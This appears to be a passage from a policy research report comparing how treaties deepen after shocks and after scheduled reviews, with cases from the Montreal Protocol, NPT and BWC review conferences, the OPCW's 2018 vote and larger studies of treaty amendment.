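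But amending the Protocol was slower than adjusting it and covered fewer parties. By 18 November 2026, 176 of its 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica. The 22 that had not include Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine.

Early results suggest that the amendment has changed states' behavior. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties have met their first targets. In developing countries the decline began in 2023, a year before their first limits applied, so governments and companies may have been preparing for the controls or responding to other changes in the market. These figures come from the Secretariat and are based mainly on what governments report.

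### Emissions that governments had not reported

In 2018 atmospheric scientists announced that emissions of CFC-11, one of the five CFCs the protocol originally controlled, had been rising since about 2012. Governments had reported almost no production for years, and the global phase-out date had passed in 2010. The scientists concluded that someone was making the chemical illegally. Researchers later used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China.

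This was a revealed violation, like the discovery in Iraq. The parties asked the Protocol's existing scientific and technology panels to investigate and discussed the matter at their regular meetings, but did not respond with a new treaty or new inspection powers. China stepped up its factory inspections. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

The limit on CFC-11 was already zero, so it could not be tightened. Enforcement had failed inside one country, and the world learned of it partly because monitoring stations happened to be downwind. A deeper agreement would have required more stations or a right to inspect factories. As with Ebola in 2014, the duties already existed, and the problem was carrying them out.

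The parties now face a similar discrepancy with HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas: scientists measure more of it in the atmosphere than governments' reports can explain. At the November 2026 meeting, the parties encouraged governments to share their measurements voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for further analysis. They acknowledged gaps in the monitoring network but could not agree on arrangements for new stations. Talks on better licensing, reporting and measures against illegal trade also ended without a decision. The adjustment rule makes limits easy to lower, but it does not help with inspection or monitoring, which require new arrangements and willing host countries.

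### Was ozone an easy problem?

Sceptics can reasonably object that the review process worked because there was little to disagree about. A small number of companies made CFCs, a few rich regions used most of them, and the first half of the cuts cost almost nothing. The 1989 assessment concluded that the benefits of protecting the ozone layer were undoubtedly much greater than the costs. If governments already wanted to act, almost any procedure might have worked.

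Benedick replies that the problem looks easy only in hindsight. Billions of dollars of investment and hundreds of thousands of jobs depended on CFCs. The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed strong controls, and company executives often sat on official delegations. The Americans found a European Community negotiating instruction drafted on the letterhead of a French CFC producer. Opponents within the Reagan administration tried to reverse the American position late in the talks, and some suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses.

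The treatment of halons supports the argument, though Benedick had reason to stress the obstacles that the negotiators overcame. In 1989 the technology panel found no substitute with equivalent properties and warned that a complete phase-out might increase the risk of fire. A year later the parties agreed to end halon production by 2000, except for essential uses, and in Copenhagen they moved the date to 1994, two years before the CFC deadline. They could do this partly because many uses of halons were unnecessary and existing stocks could serve the rest. The scheduled reviews revealed these details, which a negotiator could not have known in 1987.

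The objection is still partly right. Cheap alternatives, a few dominant producers and American leadership explain much of the parties' willingness to phase out CFCs, and a review clause would not have supplied any of these. But these factors do not explain how quickly the decisions became binding. At the London meeting, the same governments adopted an adjustment and an amendment on closely related chemicals. The adjustment bound every party in about eight months, while the amendment bound only those that later ratified it.

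## Scheduled review by consensus: the nuclear and biological weapons treaties

The Montreal Protocol combines regular reviews with a vote that binds every party. The parties to the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) also review their treaties about every five years, but they act by consensus, so one government can block any decision. In half a century, no review conference has added a binding duty to either treaty. The conferences have made the NPT permanent and produced many promises. For the BWC, they have also set up annual reports and an office with a staff of four.

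### How an NPT review works

The NPT's five recognised nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, in return for other states' promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Every five years the parties meet for four weeks to judge how well they have kept these promises and to agree on next steps. The conference president circulates drafts, delegations argue over them line by line, and on the last day the president decides whether to put a text forward. The rules of procedure allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but the parties have never adopted a final document that way. A disarmament plan that the nuclear powers voted against would probably change little.

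The final document of an NPT review conference records political promises and does not amend the treaty. It can help show how the parties understand the treaty, but a state that fails to carry out a promised step has not broken the NPT by that failure alone. An amendment needs the support of a majority of all parties, including the five nuclear powers and every party that sits on the IAEA's board, and the parties have never adopted one.

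| Conference | Result | Change in binding duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Indefinite extension, with a package of promises | Existing duties no longer expire |
| 2000 | Thirteen steps towards disarmament | None |
| 2005 | No agreement | None |
| 2010 | A 64-point action plan | None |
| 2015 | No agreement, after a dispute over the Middle East | None |
| 2022 | No agreement, after a dispute over Ukraine | None |
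| 2026 | No agreement, after a dispute over Iran | None |

### 1995: a decision that a majority could take

The negotiators of the 1960s gave the NPT a first term of 25 years. The treaty required a conference at the end of that term to choose, by majority decision of the parties, between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. By May 1995 more than 100 governments had co-sponsored a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension. The parties knew the proposal would win a vote, so they adopted it without holding one.

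Governments that doubted whether the nuclear powers would ever disarm wanted something in return for the extension. The parties therefore agreed on a stronger review process, a set of disarmament goals that included a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The extension took legal effect and has lasted, but some of the promises remain unfulfilled. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, as planned, but has never entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. The Middle East zone has not been established. By agreeing to the extension, the states without nuclear weapons also gave up their best source of pressure, the threat to let the treaty expire.

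In 2000 the nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and the conference listed thirteen practical steps. One was to preserve the treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. The United States withdrew from that treaty two years later without violating the NPT. At the 2005 conference, the American delegation did not want its conduct judged by the promises of 2000. Delegates spent much of the month arguing over the agenda and agreed on nothing of substance.

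The 2010 conference produced a plan with 64 actions. The plan encouraged states to accept the Additional Protocol but could not require them to. It also called for a 2012 conference on the Middle East zone, but that conference never met. The United States and Russia had signed New START, a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, less than a month before the 2010 conference opened. Their agreement probably helped the conference succeed, so crediting the conference with the cuts that followed would be a mistake.

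### The failure of 2026

When the parties met again in April 2026, New START had expired without a replacement, and the United States and Israel had twice attacked Iran. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft early to leave more time for negotiation. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the text shrank from 13 pages to eight as Viet looked for wording that nobody would reject.

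The worst dispute was over one paragraph. The American delegation insisted that the paragraph criticise Iran and state that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and complained that an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear facilities had been removed. On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus and did not put the document forward, so neither government had to block it in public.

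The United States then proposed saving the part of the text on improving future reviews by adopting it separately, but Russia and China objected, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). That part would have required the nuclear powers to discuss reports on their own conduct with the other parties. This was a modest step, and *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kimball, 2025) recounts that negotiators had come close to agreeing on it at a preparatory meeting a year earlier. The final draft weakened the requirement, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an observer's account of the last day. It limited the duty to report to the next review cycle instead of every cycle, and replaced an open discussion with a "private plenary".

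The last three conferences broke down over regional disputes. In 2015 the United States blocked a proposal for a conference on the Middle East zone, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also advises against using review conferences to judge active crises, but suggests that another dispute might have prevented agreement if the one over Iran had not. Viet had removed the paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia from the final draft, apparently to satisfy Russia. This upset Japan, South Korea and several European governments, and the conference still did not reach consensus.

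Regional quarrels prevented agreement on a final document, but agreement would not have deepened the treaty much. The five nuclear powers, which disagreed about almost everything else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The final draft no longer called disarmament urgent or mentioned a successor to New START. Other states kept a passage supporting the test ban, despite American opposition. The draft would also have reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). The best possible result therefore consisted largely of promises that states had already made.

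The conference also shows how a revealed violation can obstruct a consensus review. The IAEA's board can decide by vote, and in June 2025 it found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement. Eleven months later the conference, which needed Iran's consent, could not repeat the finding. The next review will take place in 2031.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

The BWC took effect in 1975 and was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons. It forbids states from developing, producing or keeping biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of its own conduct.

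In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States publicly asked about the cause in March 1980, during the first review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials replied that the victims had eaten tainted meat. According to the National Security Archive, the news agency Tass dismissed the accusation as an attempt to stir up the arms race, in an article entitled "A Germ of Lying".

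American officials were also accusing Soviet allies of spraying a fungal poison, known as "yellow rain", on people in Southeast Asia. Many scientists later concluded that the yellow spots were bee droppings. Without inspectors, other governments had no reliable way to tell the accurate accusation from the doubtful one.

The parties returned to the problem at their second review conference in 1986. A Soviet delegation repeated the story about meat, which a passage quoted by the researcher Chas Bartolome describes as "a consciously contrived fraud". The parties also agreed to send one another yearly reports to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Diplomats call these reports confidence-building measures, and suspicion about Sverdlovsk was one reason for them. The scheduled conference gave governments an occasion to respond, but only in a way that the Soviet government would accept.

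The reports are due by 15 April each year and now cover laboratories, biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants, national laws and past weapons work. Parties revised the forms substantially in 1991 and slightly in 2011, but have not revised them since, despite major changes in biology.

For decades most parties did not file reports. A record 113 filed in 2024, about 60 percent of the membership. The number that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 by August 2025, after the treaty's support staff held dozens of training events. These figures come from a presentation by Daniel Feakes, the head of that staff, in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). About 65 percent of the reports filed so far that year were open only to other parties.

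The reports that countries file are not always read. Feakes described a survey of about 60 people at a workshop for the national officials who handle the reports. Twenty-nine percent never looked at other countries' reports, another 30 percent hardly ever did, and only 7 percent did so regularly. He also stressed that the reports are no substitute for verification. In the 1980s, for example, the Soviet Union took part in the exchange while continuing its secret weapons programme.

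### The Soviet programme and the talks on inspections

Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a large weapons programme hidden inside Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. The British and American governments at first pressed Moscow in private. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and the military's responsibility for the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russian and American researchers then spent two years interviewing survivors and studying public health records, and traced the spores to a military laboratory, as The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported.

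By then the Soviet Union, which had helped to write the treaty, had run the world's largest known biological weapons programme for most of the treaty's life. This was a graver violation than Iraq's, because the Soviet Union had produced weapons, while Iraq had not yet built a nuclear bomb. It led to some inspections, but under a separate arrangement, in which Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 to visit each other's sites. The visits stopped within a few years, and no foreign team entered Russia's military biological laboratories.

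The wider effort to add inspections to the BWC had begun before Yeltsin's admission. In September 1991 the third review conference asked experts to study whether verification was technically possible. They reported in 1993, a special conference authorised negotiations in 1994, and delegates started work on a protocol in 1995. A scheduled review therefore started this process, although governments already suspected that the Soviet programme existed and had just learned how much Iraq had hidden. The events of 1992 strengthened the case for a protocol.

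Under the main provisions of the draft protocol, states would declare relevant facilities, inspectors would visit some of them, and a state could request an investigation if it suspected a violation. The drafters wanted to make a government considering a secret programme less confident of concealing it, though they did not expect the protocol to expose every hidden laboratory.

The talks reached their critical session in July 2001. More than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part supported the chairman's text as the basis for a final agreement, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected both the draft and further talks based on the same approach. His main reasons were that the protocol would not make it easier to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential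 business information at risk, according to *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), published by USINFO, an American government information service. The negotiations collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, 2001).

The United States was not the only obstacle. On a less common interpretation, the talks were heading for an impasse anyway, because some governments would not accept any text without concessions that would have weakened the convention. The American statement ended the session's work on the text, so nobody can know whether those governments would have given way.

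A few weeks later, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. This was a shock in the country whose opposition had stopped the protocol, and it came just before the fifth review conference. The American government responded by spending far more on defences against biological attack, but it did not reconsider the protocol. At the review conference that December, it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the other parties suspended the meeting for a year rather than let it fail.

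### Why the violation did not lead to inspections

Iraq's secret programme led to the Additional Protocol in six years, while the BWC still has no inspectors more than thirty years after Yeltsin's admission. The consensus rule partly explains this difference. As CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) points out, the 2001 talks could have continued without the rule. But even if a vote had adopted the text, the United States would not have joined, and inspectors would have had no access to the country with the largest biotechnology industry.

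Biology also makes inspection harder. Inspectors can track uranium by weighing it, but a few cells of a pathogen can grow into a dangerous quantity within days, and a vaccine manufacturer may use the same fermenters as a weapons maker. Stocks are also easy to destroy before a visit. The American objection that inspectors would miss violations was therefore serious, even though supporters of the protocol wanted it only to provide some deterrence.

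The IAEA already had staff and a board, and it could start its reform under existing powers. The parties to the BWC had no comparable body, so they would have had to create an agency, staff it and define its rights all at once.

The positions of the powerful states may have mattered most. Iraq had lost a war and could not resist inspection. Russia was a nuclear power with a veto in the Security Council, and Western governments wanted to support its new president. The American government had helped to rescue the Additional Protocol, but it was reluctant in the biological negotiations. A majority rule would not have changed the American position, although it would have produced a treaty that a later administration could join.

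### A small office and a long negotiation

After 2001 the parties avoided the subject of inspections and held annual meetings on less divisive matters, such as national laws and disease surveillance. At the sixth review conference, in 2006, they created an Implementation Support Unit of three people to organise meetings, collect the yearly reports and help governments fill them in. The 2022 conference added a fourth staff member. By contrast, the agency that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention employs several hundred people.

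The 2022 conference also put verification back on the agenda. It set up a working group, open to all parties, to recommend ways to strengthen the convention, including "possible legally binding measures". The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) lists the group's seven subjects, which range from verification and scientific change to help for a country under attack. The parties gave the group 60 working days over four years and urged it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible.

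The December 2025 session ended without a final report, and the annual meeting of all parties began the following Monday. Parties had scheduled three days for it, but they could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. They adopted a procedural report and closed the meeting on the first day, as the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records. About a dozen delegations spoke about the dispute, and none explicitly supported Russia's position, according to CBW Events, a reporting service run by Richard Guthrie, who has followed these meetings for two decades. The 2023 and 2024 annual meetings had held no substantive discussions either.

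Progress has been better in 2026, despite a bad start to the August session. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that on the first day delegations refused to confirm in public some passages they had accepted in private. Guthrie wondered afterwards whether the group needed "a shock to the system". The pace then improved, and by the end of August delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text.

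The agreement on each passage is provisional, so a state can withdraw its consent if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification. The last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, is optimistic but has warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

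Agreement in December would still not bring inspections. The most developed parts of the draft would create one body to advise on science and another to arrange assistance for poorer countries. On verification, delegates have been negotiating which topics future discussions should cover. The group must adopt its report by consensus, and the parties must then decide what to do with it at their tenth review conference in 2027.

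### A vote on chemical weapons

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took a different course in June 2018. The treaty, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its members prefer consensus, but if they cannot reach it, two-thirds of those voting can decide a substantive matter.

The OPCW could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but it had no standing mandate to name the attacker. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint investigation with the OPCW to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal, and it ended in late 2017. In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, and Britain blamed Russia. In April there were reports of another deadly chemical attack in Syria, in the town of Douma.

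Britain and its allies called a special session of the convention's members. On 27 June, less than four months after the Salisbury poisoning, the members voted by 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia, Syria and Iran were among the opponents. The 82 votes in favour were 77 percent of those cast but came from fewer than half of the members, because many abstained or stayed away. Under a consensus rule, any one of the 24 opponents could have blocked the decision.

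The decision added to the OPCW's powers without amending the treaty, so no state had to ratify it. But outside Syria, the agency can help to identify an attacker only if the country where the attack took place asks it to. The agency's new team issued its first report in 2020 and blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017. Syria and Russia rejected the findings, and the OPCW cannot arrest anyone.

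Five months after the vote, the same members met for a scheduled review conference and failed to reach consensus on a final report. The 2023 review ended the same way. Under the same treaty, governments gave the agency a new power when they faced a shock and could vote, but produced no agreed text at regular reviews that sought consensus. The shock was probably necessary too, since the members had seldom used their right to vote on matters of this importance. The decision was also easy to carry out because an agency already existed. If the parties to the BWC had voted for something similar in 2018, they would have had to give the job to three administrators in Geneva.

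### The defence of consensus reviews

Supporters of consensus reviews point out that the treaties stay in force when their review conferences fail. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told journalists in May 2026 that all legal obligations under the NPT remain in place. Mahley made the same argument about the BWC in 2001, telling reporters that it still bound all 143 of its parties, according to USINFO (2001). The convention now has 189 parties. Only North Korea has announced that it was leaving the NPT. NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, credits the treaty and the arrangements around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states.

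This is good evidence for the treaties but weaker evidence for the reviews. States may stay because they do not want their neighbours to acquire nuclear or biological weapons, whatever happens at a review conference. But the consensus rule reassures governments that others cannot use a review to impose new duties on them, and some might not have joined without that assurance. None of the 24 opponents in the chemical weapons vote has left that convention, which suggests that the danger of driving members away can be exaggerated. However, that was only one vote, and it placed no new duty on most of the 24.

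Consensus reviews have also settled what a treaty means. The BWC's central article forbids states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons but does not mention using them. At the 1996 review conference, the parties agreed that the article effectively bans use as well. They have also repeatedly confirmed that it covers organisms made with newer techniques. If only a majority had adopted these statements, the minority could have said that it read the treaty differently.

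Another defence of reviews is that they prepare text for when governments are ready to use it. The IAEA's voluntary guidelines of 1985 did this for the Chernobyl conventions. The BWC working group may be doing the same for scientific advice and assistance, though not for inspections, and its chairman has cited the use of AI to design new viruses as a reason to hurry. If a biological attack next year made governments willing to accept inspectors, the fullest draft available would still be the one from 2001, which predates most of today's methods of editing and synthesising genes.

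Elbahtimy argues that the NPT needs agreed outcomes because treaties depend on governments' continued willingness to invest in them. Three failures in a row suggest that the parties no longer agree on what the NPT is for. Chatham House cites the 1985 review as a more hopeful precedent. Nuclear arsenals were near their Cold War peak, and Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq that was under safeguards, yet the United States and the Soviet Union set aside their disputes and helped the conference reach consensus under the same rules as the failed 2026 conference.

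## What the cases show when they are compared

The NPT reviews and the treaties after Chernobyl show that neither a scheduled review nor a disaster is enough to determine how far or how fast an agreement will deepen.

Each lag in the table below is counted from the calendar month of the shock to the month of adoption. For a scheduled review, the count starts at the previous decision on the same rules. The last column is a rough judgement of how much more states had to do.

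| Trigger and result | Text ready beforehand | Decision rule | Months | Whom it binds | Depth gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island (1979), Ebola (2014), CFC-11 emissions (2018): no new treaty duty | No | None used | None | Nobody | None |
| Anthrax at Sverdlovsk, 1979: yearly reports | No | Consensus | 89 | All parties, but only politically | Slight |
| Chernobyl, 1986: conventions on warning and assistance | Mostly | Consensus | 5 | States that join | Slight |
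| Chernobyl, 1986: Convention on Nuclear Safety | No | Diplomatic conference | 98 | States that join | Moderate |
| Iraq's programme, 1991: Additional Protocol | No | Approval by the IAEA's board | 70 | States that join | Large |
| Soviet programme, admitted 1992: no inspections under the BWC | No | Consensus | None after 34 years | Nobody | None |
| SARS, 2003: revised health regulations | Mostly | Assembly, which can vote | 27 | Members that do not opt out | Moderate |
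| Fukushima, 2011: Vienna Declaration | No | Consensus | 47 | No state in law | Slight |
| Chemical attacks, 2018: power to name attackers in Syria | Partly | Two-thirds vote | 3 | Takes effect without ratification | Moderate |
| COVID-19, 2020: amended health regulations | Partly | Assembly, which can vote | 53 | Members that do not opt out | Slight |
| COVID-19, 2020: Pandemic Agreement | No | Assembly, which can vote | 64, with the annex unfinished | Nobody yet | None yet |
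| New findings and a scheduled review: London limits on CFCs, 1990 | Yes | Two-thirds vote | 33 from Montreal, 27 from the findings | All parties | Large |
| Scheduled review: Copenhagen limits on CFCs, 1992 | Yes | Two-thirds vote | 29 | All parties | Large |
| Regular meetings: Kigali Amendment, 2016 | Partly | Amendment | About 84 | Parties that ratify | Large |
| End of the NPT's first term: indefinite extension, 1995 | Yes | Majority | Fixed by the treaty | All parties | Old duties made permanent |
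| NPT reviews, 2000 to 2026 | New drafts each time | Consensus | About 60 between reviews | No state in law | No binding duty |

Governments acted within six months only twice, after Chernobyl and after the chemical attacks of 2018. Both times an existing agency could carry out the decision, and most states had little to change. Negotiators who began without a text took 47 to 98 months. After SARS, negotiators revised the health regulations within 27 months by using drafts that were already several years old. Amending the same regulations after COVID-19 took almost twice as long, even though negotiators again had a head start.

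The months to adoption do not include the time it then takes for an agreement to gain legal force. That wait was about eight months for the London limits, and it continues in the dozens of states that still have no Additional Protocol.

Every change that took effect without each state's ratification came from a body that could decide by vote. Governments may allow votes only where they expect to lose little, so this pattern does not prove that voting makes agreements deeper.

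### Why famous cases mislead

Suppose that a hundred shocks lead to ten stronger agreements, and a hundred scheduled reviews lead to twenty. Because explosions and secret weapons make good stories, historians write about nine of the agreements that followed shocks but only four of those that followed reviews. Their readers will conclude that shocks work better, although reviews succeeded twice as often in this example.

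Real lists of cases have the same weakness. Noémie Laurens, who studies how treaties change, estimates that there are around 3,600 international environmental agreements, yet discussions of crisis and reform repeatedly cite the Montreal Protocol. Many changes to agreements are routine. According to Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, 500 international agreements of all kinds entered into force in 2013, and states modified 248 others.

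People also tend to overlook shocks that change nothing. In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland presented several disasters that had each changed policy in the United States. He explained that he had left out hurricanes because only one, Andrew in 1992, had influenced state policy as much as the disasters he included. Someone who saw only the slides would have thought that disasters reliably bring reform.

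Studies of crises can only partly correct this. Wilkinson and colleagues deliberately chose three crises with different kinds of response. One was WannaCry, a 2017 computer attack that infected more than 200,000 machines in a day and led to reforms in Britain but very little international regulation. Including a failure is an improvement, but a study that starts from crises cannot show how often agreements deepen without one. The table has a similar defect because its rows come from a few well-documented treaties.

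A fair test would start with every agreement in a field, famous or not. Researchers would define a shock by its size or the harm it caused, before looking at what followed, and would record every scheduled review, including those that produced nothing. People who did not know about the shocks would judge whether each later change added real duties. The researchers could then compare the years after a shock with quiet years under the same agreement, and meetings that followed a shock with meetings that did not. They would also have to count earlier shocks, because a test that credited only the latest disaster would miss learning that built up over several events. Birkland's model of learning from disasters depends on such accumulated experience, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's profile of him, *Thomas A. Birkland*.

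### What larger studies add

No study has run this whole test, but several cover parts of it. On shocks, Birkland's comparison of four types of disaster found that greater damage and more news coverage went with more attention to the problems a disaster revealed, though attention is only an early step toward a treaty.

Koremenos avoided the bias towards famous treaties by drawing 234 agreements at random from the United Nations' treaty collection. They cover economics, the environment, human rights and security, and date from 1925 to 2004. One set of coders recorded the problems states faced, and another recorded the clauses in the agreements.

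Most of the 234 agreements have an end date, including just over half of those on the environment and more than 80 percent of those on economics. About 70 percent let a state withdraw, and 19 percent let it escape its duties in certain circumstances. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), another chapter of Koremenos's book, reports that only 13 have neither kind of clause nor an end date. States therefore usually expect to reconsider their commitments. Koremenos (2005) found in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* that they choose an end date more often when the future is uncertain.

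An end date can make an agreement possible. In 1962 coffee exporters could not agree on permanent quotas, because Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares while African production was growing fast. They accepted quotas for a limited period and changed them in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent (Koremenos 2019, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*). The timetable kept cooperation going while economic power shifted, but it mainly redistributed the quotas. The paper's full sample measures how states design agreements, not whether they later deepen them, and it leaves out negotiations that never produced an agreement.

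In *Treaty amendment procedures*, Bélanger and Morin (2023) examined 691 environmental treaties and found amendment procedures in 335. Treaties with a procedure had an average of 1.42 amendments, compared with 0.10 for treaties without one. Bélanger and Morin sorted 489 of the 491 procedures they found into four types and could not classify the other two.

| Type of rule | How a change passes | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty |
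|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | Every party must consent, and the change binds all | 34% | 0.87 |
| Soft veto | Every party must allow adoption but can stay outside the change | 20% | 0.62 |
| Soft majority | A majority adopts the change, and other parties can stay outside it | 39% | 2.75 |
| Hard majority | A majority adopts the change, and dissenters must accept it or leave | 6% | 1.40 |

Treaties with soft majority rules change most often, partly because almost half of these rules apply only to annexes, such as lists of chemicals or species, which need frequent updating. Countries can also opt out of a change, which limits its effect. The parties to the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants have added 20 substances to the original list of 12. Australia has accepted none of the additions, India eight and China eleven.

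Powerful states seem to prefer a veto. Bélanger and Morin found hard veto rules more often in treaties that include the United States or Russia. They also found no movement over the decades towards rules that make change easier.

In *Checking for Updates*, Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023) studied 371 environmental treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015. Only 141, or 38 percent, had gained a protocol or an amendment. They estimated how various features of a treaty affected the time until its next change.

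The evidence that regular meetings lead to more treaty changes is encouraging but not firm. Meetings had no statistically significant effect when all types of change were pooled. When the types were analysed separately, a treaty with regular meetings of governments was about 3.4 times as likely to gain a protocol at any given time as one without, and about 4.6 times as likely to gain an amendment. The pooled result may reflect one unusual treaty, the convention on pollution from ships, which did not set up such meetings but has changed more often than any other in the sample. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because governments that expect to revise a treaty have more reason to arrange meetings. Committees of scientists and other outsiders did not make change more frequent.

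The clearest result is that treaties changed sooner when many of the original signatories had failed to ratify them, or when many new states had joined. China and India, with more than a third of the world's people, at first refused to ratify the Montreal Protocol because it offered developing countries no money or technology. Their refusal helped bring about the fund that the parties created in London. A few important holdouts can therefore push the parties to change an agreement without any disaster, and a scheduled meeting gives them a place to bargain.

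Laurens and colleagues conclude that dramatic outside events are not necessarily the best explanation for gradual change. This is plausible, but they did not measure such events, so their data cannot show whether shocks or meetings matter more. They also counted changes without judging how much each one added to states' duties.

### Five conditions for a shock to produce an agreement

A review of past warning shots, written for people who work on AI governance, proposes five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a shock. They are an existing institution, clear attribution, harm across borders, political alignment and available solutions. Each condition has a case that supports it and at least one that does not.

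An existing institution helped after Chernobyl, when the IAEA could bring together experts from both sides of the Cold War. Existing institutions also helped after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when central banks, finance ministries and international forums led the response, which included the Basel III rules on bank capital. But WHO already existed when COVID-19 appeared, and its members have still not finished the Pandemic Agreement.

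Clear attribution helped after Chernobyl, and its absence hindered the talks after COVID-19. It was not sufficient to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors even though Russia's own president admitted to the Soviet biological weapons programme. It was also unnecessary for the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed before scientists had agreed on what caused the ozone hole.

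The most obvious difference between Chernobyl and Three Mile Island is that Chernobyl caused harm across borders. Iraq's nuclear programme had not yet produced a weapon that could harm anyone abroad, but it led to a much deeper change than Chernobyl did, so a threat to other countries can apparently be enough to deepen agreements.

Political alignment is the hardest condition to test, because the best evidence that governments were aligned is often that they reached an agreement. The unfinished pandemic annex is evidence that alignment matters, since European and developing countries want different things from it. The 2018 chemical weapons vote is an exception, because it passed despite Russia's opposition. How much alignment governments need therefore depends on the decision rule.

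The voluntary guidelines of 1984 and 1985 gave negotiators a solution to adopt after Chernobyl. In 2015 Switzerland also had a finished text but failed to get it adopted. After Iraq, governments had no text to adopt and took six years to produce a strong one. A ready solution seems to affect the speed of a response more than its depth.

The list is useful for preparing for a crisis, but it leaves out the decision rule and the cost to the states that would have to change. Those two factors explain what happened to the Swiss amendment better than any of the five conditions. The cases also cannot show which conditions matter most. Five conditions that can each be present or absent give 32 possible combinations, but the table has only 16 rows, and several of them share the same shock.

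### How shocks and reviews work together

A shock changes what governments are willing to accept, and a scheduled review can give them a draft, a place to negotiate and a deadline. *Institutional Adaptation in Slow Motion* (Laurens, 2023) uses Kingdon's three streams to make a similar argument about the desertification agreements, that new features enter a treaty when a problem, a solution and political receptivity meet at a critical moment.

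The order of events matters. SARS struck while WHO was already revising its regulations, so newly willing governments could work from an existing draft. The ozone findings of March 1988 came two years before the parties had to reassess their limits, which gave experts time to compare options. After the discoveries in Iraq there was no suitable draft, but the NPT conference of 1995 gave IAEA staff a date to work towards. In each case, giving the shock or the timetable a fixed share of the credit would be misleading.

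Wilkinson and colleagues warn that the opportunity a crisis creates ends when attention moves on, interests regroup or another crisis begins. Scheduling a future meeting can keep the subject on the agenda longer, but it cannot preserve the political will. The parties to the Montreal Protocol used their London meeting to set a date for considering faster cuts, and they made those cuts two years later.

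Shocks and reviews also affect each other. Chernobyl eventually led to regular peer reviews of nuclear safety, and routinely collecting and comparing measurements can reveal a danger that nobody had noticed. A shock can also damage a review, as when the dispute over Iran was the immediate reason the 2026 NPT conference failed.

### Where each route goes wrong

Governments that react to a shock tend to write rules for the kind of disaster they have just seen. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States concentrated on terrorism and paid less attention to natural hazards. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, Birkland found that this shift, more than flaws in policy design, weakened the disaster management that failed during Hurricane Katrina. The first conventions after Chernobyl were also narrow, leaving reactor safety for later.

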